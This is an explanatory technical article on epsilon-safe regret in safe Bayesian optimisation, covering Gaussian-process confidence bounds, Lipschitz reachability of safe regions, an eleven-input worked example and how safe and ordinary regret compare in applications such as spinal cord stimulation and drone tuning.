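# Epsilon-safe regret in safe Bayesian optimisation

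## Searching for the best input when unsafe trials are forbidden

Epsilon-safe regret (ε-safe regret) is a score for algorithms that search for a system's best setting by trying settings out, under a rule that no trial may do harm. It is the difference between the best result the algorithm could have reached without breaking the rule and the result of the setting it tried. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019) named the score in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*. It belongs to safe Bayesian optimisation, a branch of machine learning with applications in medicine and robotics.

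Spinal cord stimulation is a typical case. Electrodes on the spinal cord can help a paralysed patient regain some movement if the electrical pattern suits the patient, but doctors have to apply a pattern to find out whether it does. Sui, Zhuang and colleagues (2018), in *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, ran 564 such trials over ten weeks with one tetraplegic patient, who performed gripping tasks while a 32-channel electrode delivered one fixed pattern per trial. Bad patterns are often painful and can set rehabilitation back. Doctors also cannot look up the safe limits. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge (2025), in *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters*, point out that sensitivity differs from patient to patient, and that slightly too much current in the wrong place is enough to start a seizure or to disturb movement and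 thinking.

The same difficulty arises in robotics. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2021), in *Bayesian optimization with safety constraints*, tuned two parameters in the position controller of a small drone. They let each parameter range from −0.6 to 0.1, although positive values were certain to crash the drone. They started with both at −0.4, which was safe but controlled the drone poorly.

### The problem

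Call the set of possible inputs D, the objective f and the constraint q. In round t the algorithm picks an input x_t from D and receives noisy measurements of f(x_t) and q(x_t). The task is to

maximise f(x) over D, while q(x_t) ≥ 0 at every trial t = 1, 2, 3, …

Both f and q are unknown at the start. If q were known, one could remove the unsafe inputs and run an ordinary search over the rest. The safety limit is zero by convention, since a requirement that q(x) stay above some threshold h can be put in this form by subtracting h from q(x). If there are several constraints, each trial must satisfy all of them.

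Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) first posed the problem in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*. They used a single function to measure both performance and safety, and required f(x_t) ≥ h. That works for film recommendations, where a harmful trial is a film the user strongly dislikes, but it works less well for robots, whose performance and safety often conflict. Berkenkamp and colleagues note, for example, that the shortest path may run close to an obstacle.

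Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee safety, because even the first trial might do harm. The algorithm therefore starts from a seed set S_0 of inputs known to be safe. In robotics, these often come from a simulation or an engineer's experience and tend to perform badly. The algorithm also needs a regularity assumption, so that a measurement at one input gives information about nearby inputs. Without one, as Turchetta and colleagues note, the only way to learn whether an input is safe would be to try it. Because measurements are noisy, the guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all trials in the run are safe, where δ is a small number chosen in advance.

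Forbidding unsafe trials is stricter than constrained Bayesian optimisation, where the final answer must satisfy the constraint but the trials need not. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Bottero, Luis and colleagues, 2024) describes one constrained method, due to Gelbart and colleagues, which combines the usual measure of an input's promise with the probability that the input satisfies the constraint. This is sensible for a design that fails only in software, where a violation wastes one run, but not for trials on a patient, whom a violation could harm.

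The probability that each trial is safe also differs from the probability that a whole run is safe. If each trial is independently safe with probability 0.95, a run of 100 trials has only about a 0.6 per cent chance of having no violations. To compare Gelbart's method fairly with safe methods, Sui and colleagues had to divide its permitted failure probability by the number of trials, which made it so cautious that it failed to find the best input.

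### Predicting the value of untried inputs

To judge an input that nobody has tried, these algorithms fit a probability model to the trials so far. The usual choice is a Gaussian process (GP), which treats the values of the unknown function at different inputs as random quantities with a joint normal distribution. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′. One common kernel, the squared exponential, is

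k(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where the lengthscale ℓ sets how far apart two inputs can be before the value at one reveals little about the other. For the drone, Berkenkamp and colleagues used a rougher relative, the Matérn kernel, with a lengthscale of 0.05, on the view that a change of 0.05 to 0.1 in a controller setting alters performance a good deal. They fixed this number before the first flight, because re-estimating it from data that the algorithm itself has chosen can produce a model whose error bars miss the true function. Too short a lengthscale keeps the guarantee and costs extra trials.

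After t measurements, collected in a vector y_t, the GP assigns every input a mean μ_t(x), which is the prediction, and a standard deviation σ_t(x), which is the uncertainty:

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + s²I)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + s²I)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here k_t(x) lists the covariances between x and the inputs tried so far, K_t holds the covariances among those inputs, I is the identity matrix and s² is the variance of the measurement noise. (The formulas take the mean to be zero before any data arrive.)

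The mean and standard deviation together determine which inputs are safe to try. Suppose the kernel is squared exponential, the noise variance is 0.01, and a single measurement of the constraint gave 1. About a third of a lengthscale away, the mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the lower limit, two standard deviations below the mean, is 0.29, which is above the safety threshold of zero. Two thirds of a lengthscale away, the mean is still 0.79, but the standard deviation is 0.61 and the lower limit is −0.42. An algorithm that uses this limit may try the nearer input but not the farther one, even though the mean is well above zero at both.

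In general the confidence bounds are

l_t(x) = μ_{t−1}(x) − β_t σ_{t−1}(x) and u_t(x) = μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t σ_{t−1}(x),

and the multiplier β_t has to be large enough that the true function lies between them at every input and in every round, all at once, with probability at least 1 − δ. Bottero and colleagues take a formula from Chowdhury and Gopalan's work of 2017:

β_t = B + R √(2(ln(e/δ) + γ_t)),

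in which R limits the size of the noise, B is a bound on the roughness of the function and γ_t is the information gain. Experimenters usually find this too cautious. Turchetta and colleagues set the multiplier to 3, and Berkenkamp and colleagues set it to 2 for the drone, while conceding that a constant roughly limits the chance of failure per trial and not over the whole run.

The safety guarantee depends on B, an assumed upper bound on the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space. This space is built from weighted sums of kernel functions centred on different inputs, and the norm measures how rough a function is by the kernel's standards. The assumption treats the function as fixed, not random. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, the preprint of the drone paper, remark that an adversary could choose the function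 and the bounds would still hold, as long as its norm did not exceed B. The alternative is to assume that the function is a random draw from the GP. Neither assumption implies the other, because such draws are rougher than any function in the kernel's space and almost surely have infinite norm.

In practice, someone has to supply a value for the bound B, and Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, suggest guessing one and doubling it when it proves too small. This is reasonable when a wrong guess only worsens performance. Under a safety constraint, however, a guess that is too low can allow a harmful trial before anyone has reason to double it.

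Many safe algorithms also use a Lipschitz constant L, a limit on how fast the constraint can change:

|q(x) − q(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′),

with d a distance between inputs. If the lower bound at some input is 0.6 and L is 2, everything within a distance of 0.3 must be safe. The bounded norm already implies a property of this kind. Turchetta and colleagues point out that q is then Lipschitz with L equal to its norm bound, if one measures distance by the kernel itself, as √(k(x, x) − 2k(x, x′) + k(x′, x′)). For ordinary distances L is hard to specify, and a value that is too low can admit unsafe inputs.

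Information gain measures how much t observations can reveal about the function. For a set A of inputs it is

I(y_A; f) = ½ log det(I + s⁻² K_A),

where K_A holds the covariances among the inputs in A, and γ_t is the largest value that any t inputs can achieve. With a kernel of variance 1 and noise variance 0.01, one measurement yields 2.3 units (in natural logarithms). A second measurement at the same place brings the total to only 2.7, whereas a second one at an unrelated place brings it to 4.6. The smoother the functions that the kernel describes, the sooner new measurements become redundant and the slower γ_t grows. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, Srinivas and colleagues proved that it grows no faster than (log t)^(d+1).

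### Regret

Leave safety aside for a moment. The standard way to score a search is to compare it with someone who knew the best input from the start. Write f* for the largest value of f over the whole of D. The instantaneous regret of trial t is the gap

r_t = f* − f(x_t).

Simple regret is the gap between f* and the best true value among the inputs tried so far, f* − max f(x_t). Cumulative regret is the sum of the gaps over all rounds, R_T = r_1 + … + r_T, where r_t = f* − f(x_t), and average regret is R_T / T. If f* is 10 and four trials have true values 4, 7, 9 and 6, the gaps are 6, 3, 1 and 4, so simple regret is 1, cumulative regret is 14 and average regret is 3.5. The algorithm cannot compute any of these figures because f* is unknown.

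The right measure of regret depends on what the trials are for. *Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) takes simple regret as the primary goal, which suits a search whose trials serve only to inform one final choice. When every trial is a treatment session that a patient undergoes, the sum or average of regret over all trials is a better measure.

An algorithm is "no-regret" if its average regret tends to zero as T grows. Its simple regret then tends to zero as well, because the smallest gap can never exceed the average gap. The reverse does not hold. A search that tries the best input once and other inputs in its remaining trials has zero simple regret but may have a large average regret.

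### GP-UCB

Choosing the input with the highest predicted mean tends to get stuck on a local peak, and choosing the most uncertain input spends trials on regions with no chance of containing the maximum. GP-UCB (Gaussian process upper confidence bound), the algorithm that Srinivas and colleagues analysed, combines the two criteria and picks the input with the highest upper bound:

x_t = argmax over D of μ_{t−1}(x) + β_t σ_{t−1}(x).

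A short argument limits the gap of each trial. Suppose the confidence bounds hold. The upper bound at x_t is at least as high as the upper bound at the true best input, which is at least f*. The true value f(x_t) is no lower than the lower bound at x_t. So the gap is at most the distance between the two bounds at x_t:

r_t ≤ 2 β_t σ_{t−1}(x_t).

A trial with a large gap must therefore have been a trial with large uncertainty, and a measurement there is informative. Since total information cannot exceed γ_T, there is a limit to how many such trials can occur. In symbols, the sum of the squared gaps is at most C β_T² γ_T, with C = 8 / log(1 + s⁻²), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into

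R_T ≤ √(C T β_T² γ_T).

Srinivas and colleagues write the multiplier in the confidence bounds as √β_t rather than β_t, so the literature usually quotes the result as "of order √(T β_T γ_T)". The two expressions agree after adjusting for notation, but it is easy to lose a square root when comparing papers.

Dividing by T shows that GP-UCB is no-regret whenever β_T² γ_T grows more slowly than T. The strength of this guarantee depends on the assumption about f. For a function drawn from the GP on a finite domain, β_T² grows only logarithmically, and cumulative regret is of order √(T γ_T) up to logarithmic factors. Under the bounded-norm assumption, β_T² contains γ_T, and *On Information Gain and Regret Bounds in Gaussian Process Bandits* (2020) gives a regret rate of γ_T √T. This rate no longer shows that GP-UCB is no-regret once γ_T grows as fast as √T, which can happen with rough kernels in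 many dimensions.

Later work has tightened the regret bounds in both cases, given here up to logarithmic factors. For functions drawn from the GP, *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) lowers the bound for GP-UCB to √T. Under a norm bound, *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) reaches order √(T γ_T) with a modified algorithm on finite domains. This rate matches the known lower bounds for the squared exponential and Matérn kernels.

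None of these results guarantees the safety of the patient or the drone. GP-UCB favours inputs with wide error bars, which are the ones that may be unsafe. The obvious fix is to restrict it to inputs already certified as safe. In their 2015 paper, Sui and colleagues tested that variant and found that it sometimes stalled at a local optimum, because it passed over poor inputs at the edge of the certified set whose measurement would have expanded that set. A safe search has to use some trials to measure such inputs, and even then f* may lie outside the region it can safely reach from the seed set.

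## The region that can be reached safely, and its best value

Comparing a safe search with f*, the best value over the whole domain, is often unfair because the best input may be unsafe, or may be safe but lie beyond unsafe inputs that the search cannot cross. In their 2015 paper, Sui and colleagues instead asked for the best solution that any algorithm could find from its seed set, given the Lipschitz limit on how fast the function can change. Working with a finite domain, they defined a region of inputs and took the highest value of the objective inside it. The version below follows Berkenkamp and colleagues, who keep the constraint q separate from the objective f.

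### One step of inference

If measurements had no noise, one trial at z would give q(z) exactly, and we could use the Lipschitz limit to certify as safe every input x with q(z) − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0.

With noise, no finite number of trials reveals q(z) exactly. Sui and colleagues therefore suppose that the algorithm learns the constraint up to an error ε at inputs it already knows to be safe, and they subtract this error. For a set S of safe inputs, the one-step reachability operator is

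R_ε(S) = S ∪ {x in D : some z in S has q(z) − ε − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0}.

Each z in S thus certifies every input within a distance of (q(z) − ε)/L. This distance shrinks as q(z) approaches the safety limit, so an input close to the limit may certify nothing new. The algorithm does not know the true q that the operator uses, so the certified set S_t comes from the same inequality with the lower confidence bound l_t(z) in place of q(z) − ε.

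The ε in the operator has to be the full distance between the lower and upper bounds, and the proofs use it in that sense. Sui and colleagues introduce it as knowledge of the form f(x) ± ε, which suggests half that distance. If an estimate can be off by 0.1 in either direction, it may lie 0.1 below the truth, and the lower bound then lies another 0.1 below the estimate. The lower bound can therefore be as low as q(z) − 0.2, so the operator has to subtract 0.2. In *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost*, Baumann, Kowalczyk and colleagues (2025) place their bounds β̄ above and below the estimate, and their operator explicitly subtracts 2β̄.

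Their method also puts a lower limit on ε. It replaces the GP with a weighted average of measurements within a distance λ, which can introduce an error of up to Lλ that more data will not remove. In their robot-arm experiments L was 1.75 and λ was 0.5, so the theory would require a margin above 1.75 in the constraint's own units. A smaller λ lowers this limit but requires more trials.

Every input that the operator adds has q(x) ≥ ε, because q(x) ≥ q(z) − L·d(z, x) ≥ ε. Many other inputs with this slack may still be unreachable, so Berkenkamp and colleagues slightly overstate the reachable set when they describe learning up to ε as equivalent to requiring a slack of ε on the constraint.

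With several constraints, x must pass the test for each one, but a different z may certify it for each. Sui and colleagues (2018) give each constraint its own Lipschitz constant. Baumann and colleagues use a single L for simplicity, which has to be the largest of the individual constants. This makes the reachable region somewhat smaller if the other constraints vary more slowly.

### Repeating the step

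Newly certified inputs are safe to try, so the algorithm can learn q there too and apply the operator again. After n applications the set is

R_ε^n(S_0) = R_ε(R_ε^(n−1)(S_0)), with R_ε^1(S_0) = R_ε(S_0),

and the reachable safe region R̄_ε(S_0) is the limit as n grows. On a finite domain the process ends after finitely many steps, because each step either adds an input or changes nothing. The 2018 paper stops after a fixed number of steps T, which gives the same region if T is large enough.

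The reachable optimum, from which ε-safe regret measures the shortfall of each trial, is the largest value of the objective in this region:

f*_ε = max over x in R̄_ε(S_0) of f(x).

The objective f does not affect the shape of the region. A good input may be safely reachable only through one with a very poor value of f, and the region includes every input that can be safely reached this way.

The operator is still in use, with small changes. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) takes the constraint's norm as L and measures distance by the kernel. For example, with a squared exponential kernel of variance 1, an input z whose q(z) − ε is half the norm certifies every input within about half a lengthscale as safe. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same construction to target returns given to a policy.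 Its constraint requires a cost to stay below a limit, so it adds the margin to the cost instead of subtracting it.

### An eleven-point example

Suppose the domain is the whole numbers from 0 to 10, with L = 1 and seed set {2}. Because L = 1, x can be used to certify other inputs up to a distance of q(x) − ε. The table gives this distance for two values of ε, and the step at which each input joins the region.

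| x | q(x) | f(x) | Distance at ε = 0.1 | Joins at ε = 0.1 | Distance at ε = 0.3 | Joins at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.5 | step 2 | 0.3 | step 2 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.3 | step 1 | 1.1 | step 1 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.9 | seed | 1.7 | seed |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | step 1 | 1.3 | step 1 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 | step 2 | 0.9 | step 2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 1.8 | step 3 | 1.6 | never |
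| 6 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 2.1 | step 4 | 1.9 | never |
| 7 | 1.3 | 3.4 | 1.2 | step 5 | 1.0 | never |
| 8 | 0.4 | 3.1 | 0.3 | step 5 | 0.1 | never |
| 9 | −0.5 | 5.5 | none | never | none | never |
| 10 | 0.45 | 5.0 | 0.35 | never | 0.15 | never |

At ε = 0.1, the seed certifies its neighbours 1 and 3, which certify 0 and 4. Input 4 is a bottleneck because its distance, 1.1, is just enough to certify 5. The region then grows quickly, with input 6 certifying both 7 and 8. Input 8 has too little room above the limit to certify anything else, so the region is 0 to 8. The reachable optimum is f*_ε = 3.4, at input 7.

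At ε = 0.3, the distance at input 4 is only 0.9, so the expansion stops there. The region is 0 to 4 and f*_ε falls to 2.0. Inputs 5 to 8 are as safe as before, and all have more slack than 0.3, but the algorithm can no longer certify the step from 4 to 5.

The highest value in the domain is 5.5, but input 9 is unsafe. Input 10 is safe and has a value of 5.0, but no choice of ε brings it into the region. For any z to the left of 9, the Lipschitz condition gives q(z) ≤ q(9) + (9 − z), which is less than 9 − z because q(9) is negative. So q(z) is too small to certify even input 9, let alone input 10. On a line, a single unsafe input therefore prevents the search from reaching any input beyond it. In two or more dimensions, a search may be able to go around unsafe inputs unless they surround the target. The 2018 paper mentions that a global optimum may lie in a safe region separate from the seed's.

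### The effect of ε, L and the seed set

Increasing ε or L lowers q(z) − ε − L·d(z, x) for every pair of inputs, so any certification that works with the larger value also works with the smaller one. By induction over the steps, the region for the larger value lies inside the region for the smaller one. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that if one seed set contains another, its region contains the other's region. This holds because an input z that certifies x still does so after other inputs are added. A maximum over a smaller region cannot be higher, so f*_ε cannot rise when ε or L increases or when inputs are removed from the seed set.

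On a finite domain, f*_ε falls in jumps as ε grows. In the example, it is 3.4 for every ε up to 0.2. Once ε passes 0.2, q(4) − ε drops below 1 and f*_ε falls to 2.0. It falls to 1.5 when ε passes 0.6, and to 1.0, the value of the seed, when ε passes 1. A small change in ε may therefore leave the benchmark unchanged or lower it substantially, depending on whether some bottleneck lies near the threshold.

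Raising L to 1.2 while keeping ε at 0.1 has the same effect as raising ε to 0.3. From input 4, we can then certify only inputs within 1.1/1.2, or about 0.92, so the region again ends at 4. Setting L too high therefore shrinks the reachable region without changing the set of truly safe inputs.

Setting L too low does more harm than setting it too high. With L = 0.5, every input within 4.2 of input 6 would count as safe, including input 9, which is unsafe, and the "reachable optimum" would become 5.5. That value is not a valid benchmark for safe search, because the input that attains it violates the constraint.

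Adding input 5 to the seed set at ε = 0.3 restores the whole region from 0 to 8, and the optimum returns to 3.4. Certification is not symmetric, since input 5 can certify 4 but 4 cannot certify 5. The reachable region can therefore depend heavily on which side of a bottleneck the engineer's known safe setting lies. If the seed set were {2, 10} and ε = 0.1, the region would also include 10, and f*_ε would be 5.0. Two algorithms that start from different seeds on the same problem may therefore have different benchmarks.

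The spacing of the inputs also affects which ones the search can reach. Controller settings are usually continuous, but Baumann and colleagues, like many others in the field, replace them with a finite grid. In the example, suppose that input 4.5 also exists, with q = 1.55, halfway between the values at 4 and 5. At ε = 0.3, the search can certify 4.5 from 4 and then 5 from 4.5, which takes it past the bottleneck. So part of the drop from 3.4 to 2.0 comes from the grid's whole-number spacing. A finer grid would not make input 10 reachable, because the unsafe input 9 would still be in the way.

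### Can an algorithm get beyond the region?

Sui and colleagues say it is easy to see that no algorithm that learns the function only up to ε can certify as safe any input outside R̄_ε(S_0). Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, similarly call their version of the region the largest set that any algorithm may classify as safe. Whether these claims are true depends on how the algorithm infers that an input is safe.

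The claim holds if the algorithm relies on the Lipschitz condition alone and its lower bound at a safe input z never exceeds q(z) − ε. Suppose such an algorithm certifies inputs outside the region, and let x be the first. It must have certified x from some z inside the region, with q(z) − ε − L·d(z, x) ≥ 0. The operator would then have added x to the region, which contradicts x being outside it.

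One can also show that no cleverer use of the same information would help. Assume that q is at least ε at the seeds, and define a second function

q′(x) = max over z in R̄_ε(S_0) of [q(z) − ε − L·d(z, x)].

The function q′ obeys the same Lipschitz limit as q. It equals q − ε inside the region and is negative outside it. If the constraint is known only to within ε inside the region, the true function could be q′, and every input outside would then be unsafe. In the example with ε = 0.3, q′ takes the values 0.3, 1.1, 1.7, 1.3 and 0.9 at inputs 0 to 4, and −0.1 at input 5. The true value at input 5 is 1.9, but −0.1 is also consistent with the information available to the algorithm.

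An error of this kind can be a permanent limit. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) describes a method that bases safety only on a known Lipschitz constant and a known bound on the noise. Suppose the noise is at most E in either direction and nothing else is known about it. Every measurement may then be E too low, yet the algorithm must allow for it being E too high. The best guaranteed lower bound is therefore q(z) − 2E, and repeating the measurement need not improve it. In this setting, the region with ε = 2E is the furthest any algorithm can be sure of reaching.

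Under the usual assumptions about noise, repeated measurements narrow the bounds, so an algorithm need not stop learning at a precision of ε. SafeOpt, the algorithm that Sui and colleagues proposed, uses ε only as an optional stopping rule, not to choose its trials. Suppose that the benchmark uses ε = 0.3 and the algorithm keeps measuring input 4 until its bounds there are 0.2 apart. It can then certify input 5, continue to input 7 and find a value of 3.4, above the benchmark of 2.0. If the error shrinks as it does for an average of independent measurements, reaching a gap of 0.2 at input 4 takes 2.25 times as many trials there as reaching 0.3.

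As long as the confidence bounds hold, the lower bound never exceeds q, so Lipschitz inference can never certify more than it would with perfect knowledge of q. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that the certified set stays inside R̄_0(S_0), the region for ε = 0, with probability at least 1 − δ. Turchetta and colleagues (2016) call exploration complete if the final certified set contains R̄_ε(S_0) and is contained in R̄_0(S_0). At ε = 0.1 in the example, both regions are 0 to 8, so complete exploration must end with exactly that set. At ε = 0.3, R̄_ε(S_0) is only 0 to 4, so the final set must contain 0 to 4 and stay within 0 to 8.

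This ceiling applies only to Lipschitz inference. Sui and colleagues also assume a bound on the function's norm, which carries more information than L does, and their paper describes a variant of SafeOpt that uses it. In this variant, an input also counts as safe when its own lower GP bound is above the threshold, even if it can't be certified from a neighbour. Their limit on the number of trials then depends on the size of the whole domain instead of the size of R̄_0(S_0), since the certified set may grow beyond that region. With a periodic kernel, for example, a measurement is highly informative about inputs one full period away, regardless of what lies between.

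R̄_ε(S_0) can be read as the set of inputs that Lipschitz inference can certify once the algorithm has learned the constraint up to ε. This is a reasonable minimum to expect, but "no algorithm" is too strong a description of the 2015 result, even under the paper's own assumptions. Practical algorithms often don't rely on Lipschitz inference alone. Berkenkamp and colleagues used only GP bounds on their drone, which kept the safety guarantee but made it difficult to prove that the search would cover the whole region. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) adds a Lipschitz bound to GP bounds to certify more inputs. Bottero and colleagues define the region from the GP, without a Lipschitz constant.

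### When one trial limits the next

So far, any certified input could follow any other. This is realistic for the drone because an engineer can reset its controller between flights. A rover exploring unknown terrain, the case Turchetta and colleagues studied in 2016, has to drive from each place to the next. It may find a safe spot it can reach only by crossing dangerous ground, or one it can enter but not leave.

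They represent such problems as a directed graph. The inputs are its nodes, and an edge from z to x means that the agent can move to x immediately after z. Write R_ε^safe(S) for the one-step operator defined earlier. The graph version adds two further requirements:

R_ε(S) = R_ε^safe(S) ∩ R^reach(S) ∩ R̄^ret(R_ε^safe(S), S).

The set R^reach(S) contains S and every node the agent can enter from S in one move. The set R̄^ret(R_ε^safe(S), S) contains the nodes from which the agent can return to S along a path of any length whose nodes are all certified. One can find it by working backwards from S, first adding the certified nodes with an edge into S, then the certified nodes with an edge into those, and so on. Repeating the combined operator gives the reachable region as before, and f*_ε is again the largest value of f in that region.

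The return requirement is needed because the agent has to keep moving. If the only exit from a safe node leads to an unsafe one, entering the safe node only delays the violation by one move.

In the eleven-point example, suppose the agent can move only between neighbouring inputs, and can move from 5 to 6 but not from 6 to 5. At ε = 0.1, inputs 6, 7 and 8 still pass the safety test, and the agent could reach them from 5. But it could never return, so the region shrinks to inputs 0 to 5 and f*_ε drops from 3.4 to 2.6. The seed set {2, 10} would no longer be admissible, because the theory requires a path within the seed set between any two seeds.

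The 2019 paper by Turchetta and colleagues that introduced ε-safe regret defines the safely reachable region slightly differently. It allows an agent to take several moves to reach a new node, and the text requires the path to be safe. But the formula in the appendix follows edges out of S repeatedly without checking whether the nodes along the way are certified. Taken literally, it would admit a safe node that can be reached only through an unsafe one, which the paper's illustration excludes. The 2016 formula avoids this problem because each new node must be one move away from a node already in S.

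In ordinary Bayesian optimisation the graph has an edge from every input to every other. The agent can enter any input directly from S, so R^reach(S) is the whole domain. It can also return directly to S from any certified input, so R̄^ret(R_ε^safe(S), S) is all of R_ε^safe(S). The intersection of the three sets is R_ε^safe(S), the 2015 operator.

This result does not require an edge between every pair of inputs. In their optimisation experiments, Turchetta and colleagues connected each input only to its immediate neighbours to save computation. This leaves the region unchanged on a regular grid if the agent can move in both directions along each edge and the distance measure increases with Euclidean distance. If z certifies x, it also certifies every input closer to z than x is, and the agent can travel between z and x along a chain of such inputs.

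## The gap to the reachable optimum, and how it differs from ordinary regret

The ε-safe regret of trying an input x_t is

f*_ε − f(x_t),

the best value in the reachable safe region minus the value at the input tried. Turchetta and colleagues defined it in 2019 in a single sentence, as the regret "of not having evaluated the function at the optimum" of that region. Their formula contains a slip: it has "argmax" where it needs "max". An argmax is an input, such as a pair of controller settings, and subtracting a function value from it makes no sense. They clearly mean the largest value.

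The paper is less clear about which trials the score covers. Its algorithm, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), is an add-on to an ordinary optimiser such as GP-UCB. The optimiser suggests an input, and if GoOSE cannot yet certify it as safe, GoOSE first measures the constraint at other inputs that are already certified. In the paper's notation, x*_i denotes the inputs where the optimiser evaluates the objective, and x_t denotes those where GoOSE measures the constraint. The regret formula uses x_t, so read literally it would score only the safety measurements. The plots count both kinds of evaluation, which works because the objective and the constraint are the same function in those experiments.

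The choice of which trials to count can change the average regret a great deal. Suppose that, in the eleven-point example, the optimiser suggests input 7 and the search runs five trials on inputs 2 to 6 to certify it. At ε = 0.1, counting only the trial at 7 gives an average regret of 0, and counting all six trials gives 1.15. If every measurement is a session with a patient, all six should count, and they do in what follows.

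### Simple, cumulative and average forms

The gap of one trial shows how much that trial lost by not using the best reachable input. Over T trials, one can combine the gaps in the same three ways as for ordinary regret:

simple: f*_ε − max over t ≤ T of f(x_t)

cumulative: sum over t ≤ T of [f*_ε − f(x_t)]

average: the cumulative form divided by T.

The simple form shows whether the search has found an input as good as the best one it could reach. The cumulative form gives the total loss over all trials, including those run only to expand the certified set. The average form gives the loss per trial, and tracking it over time shows whether the search is improving.

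Suppose the search tries inputs 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 in that order. The reachable optimum is 3.4 at ε = 0.1 and 2.0 at ε = 0.3, and the best value in the whole domain is 5.5.

| Input tried | f(x) | Ordinary regret | ε-safe regret, ε = 0.1 | ε-safe regret, ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
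| 6 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.4 | −1.0 |
| 7 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Cumulative | | 19.5 | 6.9 | −1.5 |
| Average | | 3.25 | 1.15 | −0.25 |
| Simple | | 2.1 | 0 | −1.4 |

At ε = 0.1 the simple regret is 0, because the last trial finds the reachable optimum. The cumulative regret is 6.9, and no search that relies on Lipschitz inference from noisy measurements could reach input 7 with a lower total, because it has to measure 2 to certify 3, measure 3 to certify 4, and so on up to 6. Some cumulative regret is unavoidable because the benchmark is a searcher who uses the best reachable input from the first trial, which no real search can do. If the search stays at input 7, the total remains 6.9 and the average per trial falls towards zero.

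Simple regret can also reach zero while cumulative regret keeps growing. *HapBO* (2026), a paper on adding experts' written advice to Bayesian optimisation, gives an example with no safety constraint and two inputs, *a* with value 1 and *b* with a lower value *c*. The expert wrongly favours *b*, so the algorithm scales down the score of *a* by a fixed factor throughout the run. It then tries *a* only about log *T* times in *T* trials. Cumulative regret grows roughly as (1 − *c*)*T*, but simple regret is zero from the first trial of *a* onwards. The default version of the algorithm leaves this risk in place because its users run campaigns of 8 to 30 trials and judge them by the best configuration found.

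Simple regret is calculated from true values, but the search has only noisy measurements of them. A simple regret of zero therefore does not mean that the best trial can be identified from those measurements.

The idea is older than the name. In 2015, Sui and colleagues plotted what they called "a notion of regret",

f*_0 − max over i ≤ t of f(x_i),

averaged over 100 random functions with 100 random seeds for each. This is the simple form with ε = 0, so its benchmark is the best value that Lipschitz inference could reach with perfect knowledge of the function. That is stricter than the benchmark in their theorem, which promises only a value within ε of f*_ε. At ε = 0.3 in the eleven-point example, a promise of that kind allows a final value as low as 1.7, which would be a regret of 1.7 against f*_0.

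Bottero and colleagues measure simple regret relative to f*_ε but leave "safe" out of the name, so readers comparing papers have to check which benchmark each one uses.

### Splitting ordinary regret in two

Ordinary regret is the sum of two gaps:

f* − f(x_t) = (f* − f*_ε) + (f*_ε − f(x_t)).

The second gap is the ε-safe regret. The first gap depends on the two functions, the seed set, L and ε, but not on which inputs the search tries. In the example at ε = 0.1, the first gap is 5.5 − 3.4 = 2.1. Over six trials it adds up to 6 × 2.1 = 12.6, which is the whole difference between the two totals, 19.5 and 6.9.

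If a search stays inside the reachable region, its ε-safe regret is never negative, so its ordinary cumulative regret after T trials is at least T(f* − f*_ε). This lower bound grows linearly with T whenever f* is above f*_ε. If the search in the example spends another 94 trials at input 7, its cumulative ε-safe regret stays at 6.9 and the average falls to 0.07. Its ordinary cumulative regret rises to 216.9, and the average can never fall below 2.1, so the search is no-regret against the reachable optimum but not against the best value in the domain.

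We can divide the first gap further by the reasons the search cannot reach f*. In the example, the search loses 0.5 because the best input, 9, is unsafe, and only breaking the constraint would recover this loss. It loses another 1.6 because the best safe input anywhere, 10, with a value of 5.0, lies beyond input 9. A seed at input 10 would recover this loss. At ε = 0.3, the search loses a further 1.4 because it cannot certify the step from 4 to 5, but more precise measurements would recover this loss.

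The first gap is the same for every trial, so removing it does not change which of two searches does better on the same problem over the same number of trials. Suppose a second search tries 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Its total is 2.9 higher than that of the first search by either measure. That makes it 42 per cent worse in ε-safe regret (9.8 against 6.9) but only 15 per cent worse in ordinary regret (22.4 against 19.5), because much of each ordinary total is a loss that neither search could avoid.

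Liu, Liu and colleagues rely on this property in *Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025). They adjust the forces that push and pull one section of an aircraft fuselage into line with the next. For their continuous version of the problem, they do not know the best safe result, so they measure regret from a perfect fit, which may be unattainable. As they point out, this does not affect comparisons between methods. It makes the regret curves harder to read, however, because a method may still add regret at every trial after it has found the best safe setting.

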